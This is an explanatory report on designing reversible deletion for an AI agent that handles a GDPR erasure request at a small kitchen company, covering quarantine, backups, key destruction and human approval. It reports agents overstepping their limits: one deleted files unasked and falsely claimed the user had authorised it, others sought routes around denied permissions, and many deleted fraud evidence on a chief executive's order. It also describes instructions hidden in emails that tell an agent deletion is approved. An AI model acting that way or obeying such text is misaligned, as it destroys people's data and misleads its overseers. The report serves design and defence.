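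Moving a record into quarantine means copying it and deleting the original, which may have its own undo window. If the mailbox works like Gmail, an administrator can restore a message for 25 days after someone permanently deletes it. If the agent left the originals in the mail trash until 11 March, that window would close on 5 April. If it permanently deletes them on 4 March, after confirming that the quarantine copies are complete, the window closes on 29 March. A never-delete rule that bans every permanent deletion would forbid the 4 March deletion, even though the owner could still restore the emails from quarantine for a week.

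### Undo deadlines for a chain of actions

A quarantine works for data that the company stores itself. But an agent's task may involve several services, each with its own limit on undo. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas et al., 2025) proposes attaching a deadline to each action so that the agent and its owner know how long they have to undo it.

NaSh is a design for a shell (a program for giving a computer commands) that accepts requests in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into code, and NaSh runs the code in a restricted environment. The code changes the real files, but NaSh saves the old version of each one. The user can later restore the old versions or "commit" the operation, which discards them.

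For local files, Gyawali and colleagues want users to be able to put off committing for as long as possible, because someone who never saw the code may notice a mistake only much later. Disk space is the only limit, and they suggest the system could automatically discard the oldest versions when the disk fills up. This is a poor way to set an end date for personal data, because if the kitchen company bought a larger disk, it would keep the customer's deleted files for longer even though its reasons for keeping them had not changed.

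Their proposal for outside services does have time limits. The developer of a service would write an undo routine for each command that can be reversed. When an agent sends the command, the service would return an "undo context" with its answer, which states how long the agent has to reverse the action and how to do it. If one service calls another, it combines their limits and passes the earliest deadline back:

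undo deadline for the whole task = min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

Suppose that on 4 March the agent also cancels the customer's yearly maintenance visit. The fitters' booking system allows 48 hours to reverse a cancellation, but this one also releases a hired van, and the hire firm allows only 24 hours to reverse that. The booking system would therefore report a deadline of 5 March. The owner could restore the customer's folder until 11 March but could reverse the whole task only until 5 March, so somebody should check the agent's work by then.

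Erasure depends on the latest date instead. If *e* is the day on which a service's last copy disappears, then

everything erased = max(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

With the vendors' default settings, the files would be gone after seven days and the contact record after 90. The company could therefore fully reverse the agent's work for only seven days. For the next 83 days, it would still be exposed to a leak but could no longer restore everything. It can close most of this gap by giving all its systems the same end date.

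The proposal for outside services is only a sketch, and it would need every service the agent uses to cooperate. Gyawali and colleagues expect that some services will be able to undo an action but not the payment for it, and that others won't support undo at all. The deadline also applies only to undo. A service could refuse to reverse a cancellation after 24 hours and still keep the old booking for ten years, so a company that has to erase data would also need a date for deleting the saved copy.

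After each operation, NaSh would also produce a brief summary of every file that the operation added, changed or deleted, which would be useful during a short undo window. Gyawali and colleagues point out that even "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" is ambiguous, because the user may or may not mean to include hidden files and files in subfolders. "Erase everything about this customer" is at least as ambiguous, since her husband may have written some of the emails. With a summary, the owner can see on 4 March how the agent interpreted the request.

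### An erasure list for restored backups

Neither a quarantine nor an undo deadline removes data from existing backups, so the company also needs an erasure list that it applies after every restoration. Denmark's regulator recommends keeping such a list when a controller can't delete data from the backup itself, according to *Data deletion from backups*, an article by the Polish data protection consultancy ODO 24.

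The company should add the customer to the list on 4 March, when it hides her records, because it may need to restore a backup before the purge. For example, if it restores the file store on 8 March from the 28 February backup, it should use the list to put her folder back into quarantine with the original purge date of 11 March. If it restores the backup after 11 March, it should delete the folder at once.

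A safe restoration would go as follows:

1. The owner restores the backup while the staff and the agent are locked out.
2. The software loads the current erasure list from a separate place. If the list came from the backup of 28 February, it would not include the customer.
3. It returns hidden records to quarantine and deletes those whose purge date has passed.
4. Somebody searches for what the list can't match, such as her name in another customer's email.
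5. The staff and the agent get their access back.

The procedure fails if someone skips it, which is most likely in an emergency. An agent that can restore single files may skip it too, unless the restore command checks the list. The owner also needs a way to withdraw an entry. Otherwise, if the agent erased the wrong customer's records and the owner restored them from a backup, the procedure would erase them again.

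A list of people who have asked to be forgotten is itself sensitive. The company can leave out most personal details, such as names, request letters and reasons, by recording only internal record numbers, the purge date and the entry's expiry date. A customer number means little to a stranger once the company has deleted the record it belonged to.

Some records have no number, and the company may have to match an email address or phone number instead. It could store a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the original. An ordinary hash gives a phone number little protection, because anyone who obtains the list can compute the hash of every possible number and look for a match. At ten million attempts a second, checking a billion numbers takes less than two minutes. A keyed hash also depends on a secret that the company stores elsewhere, so a thief who has only the list can't test guesses.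 The company can still recognise the customer, so the entry remains personal data.

Each entry therefore needs an end date too. Once the last backup that could contain the customer's records has expired, the entry has no further use and the company can delete it. With 30-day backups that include the quarantine, the last one expires on 10 April, 37 days after the company created the entry. If an old backup is also stored on an external drive that nobody wipes, the company has to keep the entry as long as the drive exists.

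The list should also cover only records created before the erasure. If the customer orders a new worktop in May and the company restores a backup in June, a rule that deletes everything under her email address would destroy the new order.

### One key per customer

Key destruction is the only one of these methods that makes the data in a backup unreadable before the backup expires. The company encrypts each customer's records with a separate key:

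1. When a customer first gets in touch, the software creates a random key for her.
2. It encrypts each of her records with that key before it writes the record to a disk.
3. It stores the key in a separate key store, so the ordinary nightly backup contains only encrypted records.
4. On 4 March it takes her key out of use. Nobody can open her records, but the owner can restore the key within minutes.
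5. On 11 March it destroys every copy of the key.

From then on, her encrypted records are unreadable in the file store, the quarantine and all the nightly backups, while every other customer's records stay readable. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, describes a drive feature called Key Per I/O that has the same aim. Each command to write data can use a different key, so an organisation can remove one person's files from a drive that holds many people's data. The keys stay in a separate management system, and the drive loses its copies when the power goes off.

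The encryption has to withstand an attacker who doesn't have the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A surviving copy of the key is therefore a much bigger danger than guessing.

Suppose the nightly backup covers the whole server, including both the encrypted records and the key that opens them. If the company destroys the live key on 11 March, the customer's data stays readable until the last backup containing the key expires on 10 April, so destroying the live key has gained the company nothing.

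If a company never backs up its keys, one failed disk or one mistaken command from an agent would make every customer's records permanently unreadable. The company can back up the key store separately and keep each copy for only seven days. If it removes a customer's key from the live store on 4 March, the last copy of the key expires on 11 March. Until then, the owner can undo the deletion by restoring the key from a backup. If the company instead leaves the key in the live store until 11 March, copies of it last until 18 March.

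The US guidelines on wiping storage media make the same point about surviving keys. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's SP 800-88 Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to consider key destruction when:

- they encrypted all the data before storing it, including any virtual copies;
- they know where the keys are and can wipe those places;
- they wipe every copy of the keys, and also any wrapping keys, which are keys that encrypt other keys;
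- they can clearly identify and use the command that carries out the destruction.

The draft tells organisations not to use the method to purge a drive if they stored sensitive data there before turning encryption on, or don't know whether they did. It also warns against relying on the method if someone has backed up a key or left it with a third party, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those copies are stored. Software encryption programs need particular care because they often keep their keys in ordinary files.

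NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Rev. 2) on 26 September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, it brings the advice on destroying encryption keys into one section and widens the types of key that organisations may use. It also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for wiping keys, and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. The guidelines cover reusing and disposing of storage media, so following them doesn't by itself satisfy the GDPR.

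Using a single key for all of one person's records can erase too much. The company has to keep the customer's two invoices for tax purposes, and it would lose them if it destroyed the only key to her records. It needs a separate key for each combination of customer and retention period. Shared documents cause a similar problem. If the company encrypts a delivery plan for five customers with one customer's key, it will lose the other four customers' details when she leaves and it destroys her key.

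Destroying the key also misses every copy that the company never encrypted, or encrypted with a different key. The agent's own notes and summaries are the most likely to be missed, as the experiment by Ameur and colleagues showed.

### Whether a destroyed key counts as erasure

European regulators have not given a uniform answer. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Recommendation on data sanitisation and data medium destruction techniques* (2020) accepts key destruction as a way to make data permanently inaccessible, but only if the company uses a recognised encryption method and a long enough key, and nobody can recover the key from anywhere, including backups. The authority warns that this can be hard to be sure of, and that unencrypted data may remain in temporary files.

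Two recommendations in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's guide are hard to combine with one key per customer. The guide recommends encrypting a whole drive or a separate section of it, not individual files or folders, and overwriting the drive after destroying the key, in case a copy of the key has survived. It mainly concerns equipment that is leaving an organisation, where the aim is to wipe everything. A company that erases one customer can't overwrite the whole drive, and it usually can't overwrite part of a backup. It can still delete that customer's encrypted records from the live systems and let the backups expire, which removes the encrypted data by a known date.

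*Implementation of Digital Data Erasure* (Conti and Schoenenberger, 2025) describes two schools of thought on erasure, mostly in German legal writing. One holds that erasure must be irreversible and favors physical methods such as overwriting the data or destroying the drive. The other requires only that nobody could recover the data without disproportionate effort, and some of its supporters accept encryption on that basis. Many writers draw on both.

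The second school has a good argument about backups, because physical methods would often destroy other people's data too. Conti and Schoenenberger give the example of a hospital that shreds a drive to erase one patient's records and loses everyone else's on the same drive. Destroying one key avoids this. If no copy of the key exists, it is also hard to see how anyone could identify the customer by means they are reasonably likely to use.

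The first school can reply that the encrypted data still exists and that someone may break the encryption one day. Conti and Schoenenberger warn that quantum computers could easily break some methods long considered secure, such as RSA. Systems often use RSA to protect keys but usually encrypt the records themselves with a different kind of cipher, which the same attack doesn't break. The danger would be greatest if the company had encrypted the customer's key with RSA and left that encrypted copy in an old backup.

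In a Swiss dispute over bank documents that the tax authorities had obtained unlawfully, the Federal Administrative Court ordered the documents destroyed and required that all copies, including backups, become unreadable. According to Conti and Schoenenberger, the court held that deleting passwords didn't meet this standard. The case arose under an earlier Swiss law that used the term "destruction" instead of "erasure", so it doesn't settle the question under the GDPR. A password also differs from an encryption key because it may only control who can open a file, leaving the contents readable to anyone who gets around it.

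A regulator would probably accept key destruction if the company can show that no copy of the key survives and if the encrypted backups still expire on schedule. Destroying the key and then keeping the encrypted records indefinitely would be risky.

### From 1 March to 10 April

The timetable shows what happens to the customer's records if the company uses a quarantine and ordinary backups, without a separate key for each customer.

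| Date | Event | What the owner can restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The request arrives | Nothing has changed yet |
| 4 March | The agent moves the records to quarantine | Everything, within minutes |
| 11 March | The purge runs | Nothing, except by opening a backup |
| 1 April | The company's answer is due | Nothing, except by opening a backup |
| 3 April | The last copy expires if backups leave out the quarantine | Nothing |
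| 10 April | The last copy expires if backups include the quarantine | Nothing |

On the cautious reading, every copy has to be gone within a month. Both final dates fall after 1 April, so the company misses that deadline. It could meet it by keeping backups for at most 28 days if the backups leave out the quarantine, or 21 days if they include it. Shortening the undo window alone would not be enough, because even with no undo, the backup from the night before 4 March would last until 3 April.

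The company could instead follow the British regulator's more lenient approach to backups that expire on an established schedule. An overrun of two or nine days is probably defensible in the EU as well, but the EDPB has not said how much delay it will accept.

If each customer's data has its own encryption key and the company destroys the only key to hers on 11 March, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, three weeks before the answer is due. The backups still expire on 3 or 10 April, but by then they contain nothing readable about her.

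### What to tell the customer

The company should write to the customer twice. On 4 March it can confirm that it has received her request and taken her data out of use, and tell her that it plans to delete the data on 11 March. The EDPB lists good practices for this message. Some controllers give an estimated response time, explain what the person will lose, and let them ask for a copy before erasing the data. The customer may want the photographs of her sink for a claim against the manufacturer, and the company could no longer send them after 11 March.

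The second message should follow soon after the purge and no later than 1 April. If the company is German and its backups include the quarantine, it could write:

> On 11 March we deleted your data from the systems we work with, except for two invoices and the emails in which we agreed your order. The law requires us to keep the invoices until the end of 2033 and the emails until the end of 2031. Copies of the deleted data remain in our backups until 10 April. We will not use them, and if we have to restore a backup before then, we will delete your data again. If you disagree, you may complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

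If the company has destroyed her key, it can add that nobody can read the copies in the backups. Either way, it should not write "we have deleted all your data", because it still holds the invoices. The letter would also be untrue if the agent's notes and logs still contained her dialysis appointments, so the owner should check those before sending it.

### Comparing the four mechanisms

| Mechanism | Speed of undo | Reach into backups | Cost | Remaining risk |
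|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed soft deletion | Minutes, until the purge | None | Low where a product has a trash folder, higher for a locked quarantine | The purge stops running, or the original survives elsewhere |
| Undo deadlines | Depends on each service in the chain | None | High, because every service needs an undo routine | Undo ends but the saved copy remains |
| Erasure list | Offers no undo | Removes the data again after a restoration | Low | Someone restores a backup without applying the list |
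| Key destruction | Minutes, until the last key copy is gone | Every copy encrypted with that key | High to add to an existing system, low for each erasure | A copy of the key or an unencrypted copy survives |

Verdict, a business technology publication, calls key destruction the cheapest and most effective method for large companies that spread their data across cloud systems. To use this method, the kitchen company would have to replace its contact database or persuade the supplier to redesign it. It would do better to start with a quarantine and an erasure list, which together cover most of what it needs. A firm that stores medical records, or has to keep its backups for a year, has a stronger reason to pay for separate keys.

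### Different windows for different data

Seven days is reasonable for this request because the owner needs an hour at most to compare the quarantined records with one customer's letter. The earlier expected-harm calculation, which used invented figures, gave 21 days as the best window for a deletion that the customer had requested. If a leak would do €25,000 of harm instead of €10,000, which is plausible for emails that mention dialysis, the same formula gives about seven days.

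A longer undo window makes sense when the agent deletes something on its own initiative. If it removes files that it wrongly takes to be duplicates, nobody may notice until a fitter looks for a drawing some weeks later. The same calculation gave 54 days for a deletion with a 2% chance of being wrong. The company can shorten that period by having somebody check the list of deleted files each Friday, so that mistakes are found sooner.

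Old quotes are different again, because the company deletes them when their retention period ends. A month in quarantine is manageable here, but the company still holds the data during that month. If it has decided it needs quotes for six months, it should move them to quarantine after five, so that the purge happens when its reason for keeping them ends.

A saved password can have a very short undo window or none. The owner can set a new password in a minute, but a thief who finds the old one in the quarantine may be able to open the whole mailbox.

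Much of what agents have destroyed by mistake, such as program code and lecture notes, contains little or no personal data. Storage limitation doesn't apply to a price list or a standard cabinet drawing, so the company can safely keep every old version under a never-delete rule with no end date. But storage limitation does apply once someone writes a customer's name and address on the drawing, so the company should store such details separately.

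## Who may approve a permanent deletion

On 11 March a scheduled program permanently deletes the customer's records. The never-delete rule doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the agent. The company must still decide who has the authority to make a deletion final.

### Four ways to divide the work

The company could choose any of these arrangements:

1. **Refusal.** The agent won't delete anything permanently and hands the task to a person.
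2. **Permission.** The agent asks a person and deletes the data after an explicit yes.
3. **Hide and purge.** The agent can only hide data, and a separate scheduled service deletes it when the undo window ends.
4. **Written policy.** The agent deletes data alone, within a retention policy that the company has written down.

| Arrangement | The agent picks the wrong records | The person approves without reading | Nobody acts |
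|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The person may notice before deleting them | The person deletes the wrong records | The data stays and the company misses its deadline |
| Permission | The person may say no | The agent deletes the wrong records at once | The data stays and the company misses its deadline |
| Hide and purge | The owner can restore them until the purge | The purge deletes the wrong records a few days later | The purge runs on time, and any mistake becomes final |
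| Written policy | The agent deletes them at once | A mistake in the policy affects every record it covers | The agent deletes on time |

Refusing to delete protects the data from the agent, but a person then has to remember to erase it. If the agent mentions its refusal only in a chat log that nobody reads, the customer's data may stay for years, so the agent should create a task with a named person and a due date. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents usually look for another route when someone denies them permission, so a technical limit should also prevent the agent from deleting the data.

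Permission to delete has to come from a record the agent can't write itself. In a test episode in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a user asked an agent only for a list of old files that might be worth removing. The agent deleted the largest and least used ones, and claimed the user had authorised this and wanted to skip the confirmations.

Under hide and purge, the company can meet its deadline even if everyone forgets the request, and still has some time to correct mistakes. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument that the system storing an agent's memory, rather than the agent, should enforce deletion and retention limits, because the data outlives any one agent, several agents may share it, and an agent busy with a task will use whatever helps it finish.

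The agent's account should have no right to delete permanently. Software that guesses which commands are deletions is a weaker barrier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools by what they do, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

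### How carefully people approve

Both refusing and permitting a deletion depend on a person who reads the request before approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers programming work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

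Anthropic sells the automated check and published the result to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also were not risking their own projects, so the kitchen company's owner would probably be more careful. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a request to delete the wrong customer's folder looks just like a request to delete the right one.

Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One of those seven permanently deleted an old work timesheet. Among participants who had to approve every action, 12 of 34 allowed the deletion. In a second group, who saw only the actions that a model had escalated, 16 of 44 allowed it.

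A third group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action. For deletion, 29 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which only postponed the decision, and 17 of those 29 then approved deleting the timesheet. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the finding that at least a third of each group approved the deletion. Some of those who approved may not have minded losing an old timesheet.

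Reports from real use suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

A better prompt would show the customer's name, the number of records and whether anyone could still restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether data can be recovered. Fewer, larger decisions may help too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully, although plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Replayed agent runs suggest that sorting actions by reversibility doesn't by itself reduce the number of prompts, so the owner should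 approve one list per customer instead of approving sixty emails separately.

The owner should also be able to edit the list, because a yes-or-no question doesn't let them remove, say, two invoices from it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers using Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can have the agent ask for simple confirmation or return control to a person who can change the details first.

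### How well agents follow retention rules

A written policy avoids approval fatigue but depends on the agent applying it correctly. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent follows a company's retention schedule, or respects a legal hold, when it deletes the company's records. The nearest evidence concerns agents' own memories and other kinds of company policy.

Goel and colleagues tested memory systems with 100 requests to forget a fact from earlier conversations. They counted a success only if the agent could state the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards. The best system, their own MilaMem, succeeded 47 times, and another, Letta, succeeded 19 times. Three others never succeeded, partly because the test setup gave them no way to act on a request in ordinary language.

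Researchers also gave MilaMem twelve rules, such as "Do not retain the user's health information," each of which banned one category of fact and allowed the other eleven. Without enforcement, the system stored everything. When a language model screened each fact before storage, the system stored at most 15 of the 96 banned facts, but it also lost about 16% of the permitted ones. The test covered only storage, but an agent that made permanent deletions with the same error rate would destroy about one in six of the records the company wanted to keep.

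*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) tested agents on a company's purchasing policies, in ten scenarios with four runs each. The best setup complied 88% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 95% with Sonnet 4.5, both now old models. Agents that searched for policy text similar to the request did worse. When an employee asked for notebooks, the search missed a general rule in the finance policy because the rule didn't resemble the request. An agent could miss a legal hold in the same way, since a memo about a lawsuit over a sink has little in common with an instruction to clear out old photographs.

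Even 95% compliance would mean 50 wrong decisions in 1,000. A rule such as "delete quotes six months after the last contact" needs no judgement once each quote has a date, so an ordinary scheduled program can apply it. The agent can help sort the records, and the undo window gives the owner time to find any it sorted wrongly. For customers' data, the evidence therefore favors hide and purge over letting the agent delete alone.

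### Whether a vendor's prohibition excuses the company

Suppose the agent refuses to delete the customer's records because its vendor prohibits permanent deletion. Nobody takes over the task, and the company still has everything in June. The owner might say that the company's software wouldn't allow the deletion. The argument against this excuse has four steps:

1. The GDPR gives the controller the duty to erase.
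2. The controller chose the agent as a means of handling the data.
3. The vendor's prohibition limits one tool, and the company can still delete the data by hand or with other software.
4. The company is therefore responsible if nobody erases it.

The GDPR supports the first two steps. Article 17 sets out the duty to erase, and Article 24 requires the controller to take measures that ensure compliance and to be able to demonstrate it. Under Recital 74, which the EU's Court of Justice quotes in a judgment (CJEU, 2023), the controller is also responsible for processing carried out on its behalf. Spain's AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing that the controller selects and configures, and expects the controller to consider alternatives if a service is unsuitable.

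The third step may fail if the vendor also hosts the data and offers no other way to delete it. Such a vendor is normally a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract that obliges it to help the controller answer people's requests. The company may then have a claim against the vendor, but it must still erase the customer's data. This problem doesn't arise with a browser extension that won't press the delete button in another company's mail program, because the mailbox's owner can press it.

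The customer could also claim compensation for any damage. Article 82(3) exempts a controller that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. In the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a lawyer had objected to marketing from juris, a legal database company, but kept receiving its leaflets. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections, and that either an employee had not followed instructions or complying would have been too burdensome.

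The Court rejected both defences, according to the law firm William Fry. A controller can't escape liability simply by blaming someone who acts under its authority, and it has to ensure that its employees apply its instructions. The ruling concerns people, so it doesn't directly cover software. But it would be strange if a company could avoid liability by giving a task to an agent when it would still be liable if it gave the same task to an employee. The kitchen company would also find it hard to deny responsibility for a limit it knew about when it installed the agent.

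SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* explains that a controller can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a missed deadline is not sufficient. A controller meets that test if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, as when a company reads its vendor's prohibition and arranges no other way to delete data. If the vendor had introduced the prohibition overnight, the company would have a better defence for the first few days. Vendors change such rules, as Anthropic did with Claude in Chrome, so the company should check regularly that its deletions are taking place.

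### What the Spanish guidance requires of an approval

The AEPD's guidance of February 2026 lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. It advises organisations to build in checkpoints where a person must approve such actions.

Read strictly, this would rule out a written policy that lets the agent delete permanently on its own. But the guidance also lets autonomy vary with risk, so an agent could probably delete duplicate supplier catalogues without asking. It doesn't discuss whether a scheduled purge needs separate approval each time, but it recommends that unused memories expire automatically, so it is unlikely to require a person's consent for every record. A reasonable reading is that a person should approve the purge schedule and be able to stop it.

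The AEPD also says that effective supervision requires a person with the authority to change the outcome, enough training to judge it, independence from pressure, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. An owner who approves deletions on a phone between appointments has the authority but probably not the time. For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from it.

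The guidance warns organisations not to put all the blame on the supervisor when something goes wrong. A supervisor's responsibility has limits and can't replace the controller's own care in designing the system. If the office manager approves 400 deletions in one afternoon and one is wrong, the company also has to explain why it asked one person to approve so many.

This is one regulator's advice, but it draws on the GDPR, and the law firm Freshfields considers it relevant well beyond Spain. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* says no other European authority has published anything on agents in comparable depth.

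### Forged erasure requests

Someone who wants to destroy another person's records can send an erasure request in that person's name. If the kitchen company acted on such a request, the customer could lose the photographs she needs for her claim about the sink.

*Article 12*(6) of the GDPR lets the company ask for proof of identity only if it has "reasonable doubts" about who is writing. Inside Privacy's *Guidance on how to identify data subjects* gives two examples of such doubts from a Bavarian regulator: the writer asks for a reply to new contact details, or the request has an unusual form or wording.

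Ireland's regulator found that Groupon had broken the GDPR by asking a man for his national identity card before it would erase his data, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Groupon eventually erased the data without the card, which the regulator took as evidence that the company had never had reasonable doubts about his identity. Under guidelines on the right of access published by the Polish regulator UODO, any extra information requested must be proportionate to the type of data and the possible damage.

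A less intrusive check is for the company to hide the records and write to the customer at the address already on file. If she didn't send the request, she has until the purge to object. If the company has real doubts, it should wait for her answer before purging anything. This check fails if an impostor controls her mailbox, so for records she couldn't replace, the company should also call the phone number on file.

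An email can also contain text meant to direct the agent, such as a claim that the owner has approved immediate deletion. The AEPD warns that attackers can hide such instructions as white text on a white background, and that someone who gains control of an agent can use it to delete data on a large scale. Anthropic says Claude in Chrome is not allowed to carry out any instructions from emails or web content.

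The company can't ignore emails that ask for erasure, because a genuine request creates a legal duty. The email should start the company's erasure procedure without giving the agent permission to delete anything. Approval to delete should come through a separate channel that the sender can't reach, such as a button in the owner's account.

The AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard called the "rule of 2". An agent should have human supervision if it reads uncontrolled material, has access to sensitive data and takes automatic actions. The kitchen company's agent does all three. Taking away its power to make permanent deletions removes one dangerous action, but the agent could still send her data to a stranger.

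### Hard cases

When the owner tells the agent to empty the owner's own trash, one confirmation that states the number of items and the date of the newest should be enough. The instruction comes directly from the person entitled to give it, and refusing outright protects very little. The agent should not delete anything it moved there itself within the undo window, since the owner may not know about those items and some may be mistakes.

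The owner's confirmation is less reliable if the trash holds other people's data. A shared folder's trash may contain a colleague's drafts, and the colleague should have a chance to restore them first. Most customers lose nothing when the company permanently deletes their old emails, but one may need hers for a claim. The owner can't tell any of this from a prompt that reads "Delete 212 items?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

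The purge service should check each record's number against a list of current legal holds immediately before deleting the record. If it can't read the list, it should stop and alert the owner. Neither the agent's search nor the approver's memory is a safe substitute for this check. An approval for one customer's erasure should never override a hold.

Thousands of requests at once would make individual approval nearly impossible. If 5,000 people write after a data breach and each check takes two minutes, one person needs about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. The company can't assume it will get more time. In an erasure case, the Berlin DPA (2020), the city's data protection authority, told a company that the GDPR allows no automatic extension and that the specific case must be examined first.

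The owner could approve the procedure and then check a random sample. If 300 of the 5,000 cases contain no mistake, the error rate is probably below 1%:

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n* = 3 / 300 = 1%

At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 50 customers could still have lost the wrong records, so the company should check the sample while it can still restore everything. It should also check unusual cases separately, such as customers with open orders, because a random sample may miss them. The AEPD recommends circuit breakers, which automatically stop an agent when it does something abnormal. A sudden jump in deletions would be a sensible trigger.

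In the last case, someone asks an agent to remove records of its own mistakes. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more extreme version in January 2026. An agent monitored messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. It saw an employee's messages about finding fraud, followed by a call for help from the basement. The chief executive then told it to suppress everything the employee had sent that day.

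Rivasseau ran the simulation ten times with each of 16 models. The agents deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Four models never deleted any, and seven did in every run. The models are now old and the prompt strongly pushed them to obey, so the figures don't predict how a current agent would behave in an ordinary office. But they are a good reason not to rely on an agent to refuse an improper order to delete evidence.

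A log of the agent's mistakes may contain customers' data, so the company can't keep it forever. If the agent deletes the wrong customer's folder, the company can remove that customer's name and messages from the log once it no longer needs them, and still keep the time, the command and the cause for its internal record of data breaches. Neither the agent nor the person who approved the mistaken deletion should decide what to remove from that record. In a company with only one owner, an outside accountant or data protection adviser could decide.
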